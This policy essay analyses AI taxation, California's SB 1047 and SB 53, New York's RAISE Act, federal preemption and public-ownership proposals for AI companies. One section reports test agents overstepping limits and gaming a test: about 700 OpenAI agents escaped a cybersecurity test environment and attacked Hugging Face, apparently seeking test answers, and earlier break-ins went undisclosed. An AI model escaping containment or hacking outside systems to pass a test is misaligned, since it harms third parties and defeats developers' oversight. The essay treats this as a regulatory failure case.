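In September 2026, British civil society groups wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and his chancellor, asking them to keep the UK's digital services tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026)). Legislators would have to decide what to cover, because a paid chatbot service does not clearly count as a search engine, a social media platform or a marketplace.

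*34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali, 2026), lists a digital services tax among the options for local, state and federal governments in the United States, alongside a token tax, which charges for the amount of text a model processes. Ramzanali says both AI companies and the businesses that use their products would pay this group of taxes. He explains that a tax on revenue appeals to people who worry that AI contributes too little because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have revenue but are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

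The same fact is the main objection to the tax. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no profit would owe $300 million under a 3 percent tax, and would have to raise the money from investors or customers. Customers would probably pay a good part of it, because each question an AI model answers uses computing power that costs money. The tax could also be collected at more than one stage. If a software firm pays €100 for access to a model and sells its own AI product for €150, and the tax covers both companies, the government collects €3 on the first sale and €4.50 on the second, a total of 5 percent of the final price.

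The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *Future tax policy*, think it matters more whether a tax falls on the use of AI services or on the capital behind them, since that determines whether it undermines innovation. Others would skip new taxes and extend value-added tax (VAT), a general sales tax that businesses can reclaim on what they buy. A speaker quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* argues that an AI excise tax would be regressive and that companies would pass it on to consumers. Hebous and colleagues also prefer VAT for digital services, partly because its credits prevent tax from piling up at each stage of production. They estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services, including domestic ones, could bring in at most 12 percent of all tax revenue in advanced economies. Digital services taxes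 raise less than 0.1 percent in most countries that have them.

VAT has a political disadvantage, however, because voters know they pay it. Much of the appeal of a digital services tax is that it seems to fall on a foreign company.

Governments also disagree about where to discuss the matter. Rebecca Burch, the top US delegate to the OECD, said in June 2026 that AI did not belong in the talks on taxing the digital economy because the negotiators would never finish defining the problem (Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026)). She may be right about the difficulty, but her position also suits a country that is home to most of the leading AI companies. American voters are less protective of the companies when their own governments would get the money. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported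 new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

### Which government gets the money

Digital services taxes have drawn support across party lines in Europe and Canada. A Conservative chancellor announced Britain's tax in 2018, and Labour kept it after winning power in 2024. In Italy, a coalition that included the hard-right League wrote the first version, and a coalition that included the center-left Democrats put the tax into effect. Conservatives and the far-right Freedom Party proposed Austria's tax, and a Socialist-led government introduced Spain's. In October 2025, France's National Assembly voted 296 to 58 to double the rate to 6 percent, although it later rejected the budget bill that contained the increase. In Canada's 2019 election, both the Liberals and the Conservatives promised a 3 percent tax.

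The agreement did not extend to countries that stood to lose. When the European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax in 2018, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland resisted it, and EU tax laws need every government's consent. Ireland collects corporation tax from the European headquarters of several American technology companies. Costa's proposal has a better chance of attracting governments because it would reduce their own contributions to the EU budget, but Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* reports that member states are divided.

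Opposition in Washington was equally bipartisan. In 2023, the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee jointly pressed Biden's trade representative to act against Canada's tax, and the administration opened a formal trade dispute the next year. Center Forward's *The Price of Going Digital* (2025) describes a consistent American preference for comprehensive global reform over national measures.

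But American politicians have not always objected to taxing the same companies' revenue. In 2021 Maryland's Democratic legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto and taxed digital advertising at rates of up to 10 percent, with the money going to Maryland. The state also barred companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the ban violated free speech.

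Rival parties in the same country share a motive to support a tax that seems to raise money from foreigners, so agreement among French or British parties is weak evidence that the tax is well designed. Agreement among American parties that it is unfair is weak evidence for the same reason. Evidence from Amazon suggests that European sellers and shoppers paid most of the tax that European governments collected on its marketplace, although both the European and American parties had assumed that American companies would pay.

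## Do rules that AI companies endorse change what they do?

California offers a good comparison for judging whether a safety rule changes how the companies it covers behave, because the same state senator, the Democrat Scott Wiener, wrote two bills about the same danger. Most of the leading AI companies opposed the first, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which Meta and OpenAI welcomed once it was law.

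### Two bills by the same senator

Both bills concern frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Both address disasters. SB 1047 defines them as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and SB 53 defines them as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The table compares the two texts, using *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* and *California SB 53 September 2025* from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

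| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spend over $100 million training a frontier model | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A published report with each new model |
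| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have caused harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Regulator | A new nine-member board | No new board |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft against, Anthropic cautiously in favor | Anthropic in favor before it passed |

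SB 53 holds AI companies responsible for publishing a safety plan and following it, whereas SB 1047 would have held them responsible for how dangerous their models were. SB 53 made California the first American state to impose specific transparency duties on AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre.

SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's. Under SB 1047, a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a penalty of $100 million, and $300 million for a repeat violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for a company in its upper tier. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, in that the state can seek a penalty over a missing document or a false statement even if nobody was harmed. SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only to violations that hurt people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

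The fight over SB 1047 did not follow party lines. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. OpenAI's letter of opposition quoted one of them, Zoe Lofgren, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), and the final Senate vote was 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

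When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use them. But SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it adds a test of company size that has nothing to do with risk. Three trade groups pointed this out in 2025, citing the expert group Newsom set up after his veto, which had advised against thresholds based on the developer. Since SB 53 did not fix the fault Newsom found in SB 1047, it more likely became law because it required less.

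### What legislators removed

Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself, and the California State Assembly lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. Besides raising the revenue threshold and dropping audits, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. In several categories, companies now have to report only incidents that cause harm. Companies also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

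Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on 8 September 2025, three days after the last of these amendments. The timing doesn't prove that the amendments persuaded Anthropic, since it had cautiously supported a much stricter bill the year before. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure and criticized SB 1047 for dictating technical methods. Other companies followed only after the signing, when Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had opened a path toward harmonization with the federal government, as Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI had asked for something similar in August, when it wrote to urge the state to keep its rules in line with federal and global ones.

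Even after the cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. The Assembly's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so these objections may partly concern an earlier draft.

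Some of the removals did not concern the companies' costs. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the new protections. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. An engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a violation.

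### A rule that matched existing practice

SB 53's supporters said that it wrote existing practice into law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". According to the law's preamble, the major developers already write and publish such frameworks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the law requires "something that Anthropic actually already does". A company that already publishes a long safety report with each model complies automatically if the report contains the required information.

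On this evidence the law has little depth for Anthropic, and probably not much for the other large companies that had been publishing frameworks. But the preamble also finds that not every developer's reports were consistent or sufficient, so the law may require more of developers whose reports fell short. Anthropic also argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. If that is right, the law should be compared with a future in which standards slip, and it would have some depth even if it only held companies to their existing practice.

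Wiener, however, had described SB 1047 in much the same way. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large companies had already made. If both bills codified existing promises, the best explanation for the companies' very different reactions is that SB 1047 would also have required outside auditors, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and provided for damages.

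SB 53 added one real obligation by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks or risk a penalty. But each company writes the framework itself, and the law sets no minimum standard. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less or to make their promises vaguer.

The first public dispute was about wording of that kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI read its framework differently and told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. Penalties will be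 hard to impose if a company can defend itself by interpreting its own framework.

### New York moves to California's terms

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

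Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The final terms keep the 72-hour deadline and create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. But they cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, drop the ban on release, and apply the main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while asking for a federal law.

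Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Other states did copy it, including its weak points. By September 2026, the California, New York and Illinois laws all required companies to report only "critical safety incidents", according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

### The attack the law did not cover

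In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing experimental models on a cybersecurity exercise, about 700 of its AI agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking for the test answers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents reached five customer datasets. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers.

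*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The reason is how the law defines a reportable incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts if it causes harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

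SB 1047 defined an incident much more broadly than SB 53. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of a model's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it increased that risk. So the narrower wording of SB 53, which its opponents had asked for, decided whether the law applied to the most serious AI incident of its first year. Wiener now says that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

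OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, although it had no legal duty to do so. But its agents had also hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and according to *Media Monitor* it disclosed neither until outside researchers found out. A lawsuit of 16 November by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

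California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. A court could use a very different count, such as the number of people misled. The suit also seeks orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter much more than the fines.

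OpenAI did change its conduct in August, when it reported that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Public embarrassment, an angry victim and demands from state officials are enough to explain the change. Earlier that month, 15 attorneys general had demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). All 15 were Republicans, as Whitford (2026) noted in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, and Bonta is a Democrat, so this was an agreement between rivals that the regulated company did not want.

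SB 53 may have effects that outsiders can't see, because the risk summaries that companies send the state are confidential. The attack came from models under internal testing, and those summaries are supposed to describe that kind of risk.

### A coalition against overriding the states

States could pass these laws because Congress had not stopped them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a budget bill with a clause that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Many large technology companies and investors wanted federal law to override state AI laws, though Amodei publicly opposed the clause. Other opponents included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, Republican governors, and attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

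That vote was nearly unanimous, but it shows little about which AI rules the senators wanted. Suppose 90 senators belong to three groups of 30. One wants to keep state laws that protect children, another dislikes Washington overruling the states on anything, and a third fears the power of technology companies. All 90 vote to remove the clause. If they then tried to write a national law, the first group might ask for rules on children's chatbots, the second for no federal law at all, and the third for licenses for large developers, with 30 votes for each proposal.

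People can block a measure if they agree that it is worse than the status quo, but to write one they have to find a single text, among many possible ones, that enough of them prefer to the status quo. Senate procedure also makes blocking easier. Opponents could remove the clause from the budget bill with a simple majority, but a new AI law would usually need 60 votes to reach a final vote, and then the approval of the House and the president.

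The margin also exaggerates how much senators disliked the clause. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote still had consequences, because California enacted SB 53 three months later and New York enacted its law before the end of the year.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, but Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

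In 2026 child safety became part of the offer. The White House's legislative recommendations that March began with protections for children and ended with a request to override burdensome state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had led the effort to remove the 2025 clause, released a draft bill that also combined the two. In the invented Senate, this would give the senators who care most about children a reason to leave the blocking coalition. But even if all 30 left and the 10 senators outside the three groups joined them, the sponsors would have only 40 votes. They would have to win over a second group, perhaps by offering federal safety rules for the most powerful models.

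Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October 2026, made an offer of that kind. Critics attacked it both for reaching too far and for asking too little. If Congress does agree on a text, SB 53 will give way without a court fight over what the legislature intended, because it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Voluntary promises and a compulsory order

Voluntary schemes are the easiest kind for companies to endorse. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that signed can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. Even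 so, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It seemed just as undemanding, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

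The export controls had no coalition behind them and Anthropic had not endorsed them, yet they changed what it did far more than any law it had supported. They also made cooperation with the voluntary order harder to interpret. A company that shares its models with a government that has just withdrawn a competitor's may be protecting itself, so its cooperation is little evidence of whether it thinks the scheme is good.

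None of this makes the export controls a sound policy. Companies can plan around a published rule, and courts can check whether officials followed it. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so neither companies nor the public could tell what a model had to do to pass. The measure was binding, but rivals could hardly have agreed on unpublished terms.

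### Disclosure as a first step

Defenders of disclosure laws argue that legislators can build on them. Companies get used to writing down their safety practices, officials learn what to look for, and a later law can raise the standard. The Montreal Protocol became stricter in roughly this way. SB 53 prepares for this to some extent, because from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But the department can only advise, whereas the members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by voting.

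California tightened its rules in the law's first year. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits the bill covers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but it supported both of these bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic also supported them, according to PULSE's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a summary of news coverage. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them as rules specific to California.

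As Xinhua describes them, these laws regulate AI auditors and cover an audit only if a company needs it to comply with some other state law, although some headlines called them the first American laws to require independent audits of AI. They are therefore a weaker commitment than SB 1047, which would have required every covered developer to get an audit each year from 2026. This makes OpenAI's change of position easier to understand, though the Hugging Face attack may also have persuaded the company that outside checks were necessary.

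Newsom went further on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. The order revives parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It covers audits and a "kill switch" for frontier systems, according to *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), a CalMatters commentary that argues the state will need more. Both measures were in SB 1047. The further AI laws he signed on 30 September mostly protect workers (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

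There is evidence of tightening, but less evidence that SB 53 caused it. Officials were alarmed by an attack that the law did not require anyone to report, and they learned of it from OpenAI's own announcement. Outside researchers brought the agents' earlier break-ins to light. The disclosure system contributed little, and officials with no disclosure law might have reacted the same way. The best argument for SB 53 is the more modest one that it gave stricter rules something to build on. By September 2026, California already had a legal definition of a frontier developer, an office that receives incident reports, and companies with published frameworks that an auditor could check.

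From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Unless legislators change the definition, companies will not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and the summary could leave it out.

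## Would the agreement on AI ownership survive its terms?

Trump, Sanders and Altman all spoke in favor of public ownership in AI companies in 2026, but by the end of that summer they had produced little more than a stalled bill to take half of each company's stock and a reported offer of 5 percent of one company. These terms show what each side would have to give up before a law could pass.

### From a policy paper to a stalled bill

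The fund that OpenAI proposed in April would buy a wide range of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to The Decoder. Futurism objected that this would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That objection applies more strongly to the later proposals, which would put only AI companies' shares into a fund.

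Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also privately pitched a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan on 2 June. So when Trump praised the idea on 5 June, he may partly have been repeating what Altman's side had told his officials. That possibility makes his agreement with Sanders weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately.

Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would soon meet the companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He had already ordered work on a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI. No such fund exists, and a president cannot create one by executive order, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically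 important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

When Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, he said he had not spoken to the White House about it. According to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026), he had discussed it with other senators, but none had cosponsored it. The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar shares, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

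By mid-August, the Senate had only referred Sanders's bill to the Finance Committee, and Sanders was still its only sponsor. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It is unclear how far OpenAI's talks went after July. The government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, but according to Axios, a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress. Public ownership of these companies was therefore probably still only a proposal in early December 2026.

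### What the Sanders bill would take

A company covered by Sanders's bill would pay the tax by creating new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. The company would not have to spend cash, so the whole cost would fall on its existing owners. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, notes that the government could override the board or shareholder votes that a company normally needs to issue stock.

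Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including shares that companies give employees. Suppose the government already owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company sells $20 billion of new shares to investors. It must give the government as many shares as it sells. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the new investors own $20 billion of it. The government's stake has risen from $100 billion to $110 billion, while the original private owners' stake has fallen from $100 billion to $90 billion, so half of the new money has in effect gone to the government.

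A rule that keeps the government's ownership percentage from shrinking would be hardest on companies that sell shares to cover their losses. Without the rule, the percentage would fall each time a company sold new shares, although the value of the government's holding need not fall if investors paid a fair price. So the rule mainly protects the public's voting power, and it makes new investment more expensive.

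The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI data centers, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, which is very little time if its AI runs inside its other products.

According to Leddy, a company that refused to hand over the shares would owe a penalty of only $1 million on top of the tax, and the usual penalties for failing to file would not apply. Half of OpenAI was worth about $426 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion. So the bill would force companies to comply only if the government could get a court to enforce the transfer itself.

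Sanders uses the companies' earlier statements to support his case. The bill's findings name OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who favor an AI wealth fund. But Altman had already rejected the 50 percent figure, and in the quoted passage Musk calls for federal checks and does not mention a fund.

### A thousand dollars or six

| | Sanders | OpenAI | Trump administration | Anthropic |
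|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 percent of each company, about $7 trillion in all | 5 percent of OpenAI, about $42.6 billion | No figure | No reported offer of shares |
| Compulsion | A tax that companies pay in shares | Voluntary | Case by case, as with Intel | Taxes |
| Voting rights | Full votes and board seats | No public terms | No public terms | None |
| Control | A seven-member commission | Undecided | Officials disagree | Congress, through taxes |
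| Use of the money | Checks at first, then also public services | Returns to citizens | Ownership instead of cash | Income support or investment accounts |

A fund's yearly payment to each person depends on the fund's size, the share the government pays out and the number of recipients. Sanders's office assumes a $7 trillion fund and a 5 percent payout, which comes to $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. A 5 percent payout on OpenAI's $42.6 billion would be $2.1 billion, or about $6 each.

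| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout at 5 percent | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI | $426 billion | $21.3 billion | $63 |
| 5 percent of every company Sanders would cover | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50 percent of every company Sanders would cover | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

The largest payment is 164 times the smallest. The higher percentage accounts for a factor of 10, and the wider coverage for a factor of about 16. Even if Altman had accepted Sanders's 50 percent for his own company, the yearly check would have been $63. A wealth fund can make large payments only if it also owns much of the rest of the industry, so the bill's definitions affect the size of the checks more than the percentage the two men disagreed about.

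The companies may not be able to support a 5 percent payout. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. But the government would hold the same kinds of shares as the private owners, in the same proportions, so any dividend would go to both. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable in June.

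When asked what would happen if the losses continued, Sanders said the American people would not lose money because they would get the stock without paying for it. This is true of the fund, but Americans who own shares in these companies through a pension or retirement account would lose part of the value of those shares. His answer also does not explain where the first $1,000 would come from. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund each year, so the checks, like Alaska's dividend, would depend on the annual budget.

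The administration can point to Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400 percent between the government's investment and July 2026. Axios adds that chip stocks in general had also risen a lot. One profitable purchase during a boom is weak evidence that a government can choose its investments well, and it doesn't show how a public stake would perform when prices fall.

### Checks, accounts or public services

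Saunders expects the main fight to begin once a fund exists, because whoever decides how to spend it would control the largest source of redistribution the United States has created since Social Security.

The politicians divided less neatly than in the split Saunders suggests, where the left wants public services and the right wants checks. Sanders's plan starts with checks, and Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the administration, said he opposed paying people cash from a fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Vance argued that redistribution makes the poor subservient to the rich and has never produced a stable society. He preferred "pre-distribution", which gives people ownership and bargaining power before wealth becomes concentrated.

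Saunders is still right about the deeper difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wants to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. An account belongs to one person, who can eventually spend the money, whereas a fund stays in public hands and can keep paying for services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favors a sovereign wealth fund, so the administration had not settled this question internally.

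The choice also determines who benefits. If the government divided OpenAI's $42.6 billion equally among the country's roughly 73 million children, each would get about $580, and adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing. Anthropic has also proposed universal capital accounts, but with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. Bessent and Anthropic could both support "accounts" while meaning payments to almost entirely different people.

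Sanders's bill also avoids this choice. It would let Congress divide the money between direct payments and public services however it likes, so supporters of either use can back it. But $350 billion cannot cover both $1,030 for everyone and new services, so the two sides would disagree again over the first annual budget.

### Who would vote the shares

Altman and Sanders could compromise on a stake between 5 and 50 percent, but voting power would be harder to compromise on. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". An owner with half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority, but an owner with a quarter can block very little if the others vote together. A compromise on the size of the stake might therefore give Sanders a lot of the money he wants but almost none of the control.

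His bill would give the votes to a seven-person commission, which would also choose representatives for the companies' boards. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, along with financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue these goals even when this hurt the company's other owners, who could not sue them for it. The government would receive shares of every class, so a founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would lose that control.

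Sanders's office says the president would choose commissioners from bipartisan lists, but under the bill the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. The two leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties on the relevant committee for every seat except the chair and vice chair. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for serious cause.

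If Congress had passed the bill in June 2026, Republican leaders would have drawn up every list and Trump would have chosen from them. A supporter of the bill should be willing to accept that, because opponents would sometimes control a fund meant to last for decades. Sacks, who had warned against nationalization in general terms, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

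### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to treat it leniently. DeHaven argues that the government cannot be neutral, because it buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can also sue, prosecute or subsidize them. Saunders makes much the same point about the first week of June, when the administration set up a security review for new models, told the military to adopt AI products and suggested owning part of the companies that make them.

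OpenAI's offer shows the problem. In early July, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government an interest in that decision. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like an attempt to win political favor than a way to share wealth. It could be both, since a company that wants to share its success with the public may also want its models approved sooner.

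The size of the stake affects who would feel the conflict. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's 5 percent would lose about $4.3 billion. That might worry a Treasury official, but it would lower each citizen's yearly payment by only 63 cents. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that cut the value of every covered company by a tenth would lower each payment by about $103. That would give voters a personal reason to oppose the rule, even though Sanders wants public ownership partly so that the public can slow AI down.

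One reply is that the government already has a financial interest in every company it regulates. The federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of a company's profits, a larger claim than a 5 percent stake, and agencies still enforce rules that reduce those profits. But the tax also applies to the company's competitors, so the Treasury has little reason to prefer one of them. If the government owned part of only OpenAI, it would gain when OpenAI beat its rivals. Taking the same share of every large developer would reduce this problem, but the government would still have a reason to protect those developers from new competitors.

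Good rules might also make the conflict manageable. Saunders notes that the United States has regulated defense contractors while buying from them for eighty years, and has managed the conflict, though badly, with procurement rules and recusals. Sanders's bill goes further. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years, and the commission would have to publish its votes. The commission also could not coordinate the behavior of competing companies or use the fund to rescue a failing one.

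These rules deal with commissioners' private interests, but they would not remove the public's own interest in higher payments, which grows with the fund. The best protection would be to keep safety decisions with an agency with no role in managing the fund. There is no public information on whether OpenAI's offer includes such a separation.

### Taxes instead of shares

Several politicians and writers would rather tax AI than own it. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed taxing AI and using the money to create jobs. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing the electricity that data centers use and the wealth of AI billionaires, and giving the money to displaced workers. Critics of OpenAI's offer suggested a token tax or a share of companies' pre-tax income.

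A government can raise similar amounts by owning shares in a company or by taxing its profits. Suppose a company earns $10 billion before tax. At a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, it pays $2.1 billion and has $7.9 billion left, and an owner of 5 percent of its shares has a claim on $395 million of that. Raising the rate to 25 percent would bring in another $400 million. So for a profitable company that pays out all its after-tax earnings, giving the government 5 percent of the shares raises about as much as increasing the tax rate by four percentage points.

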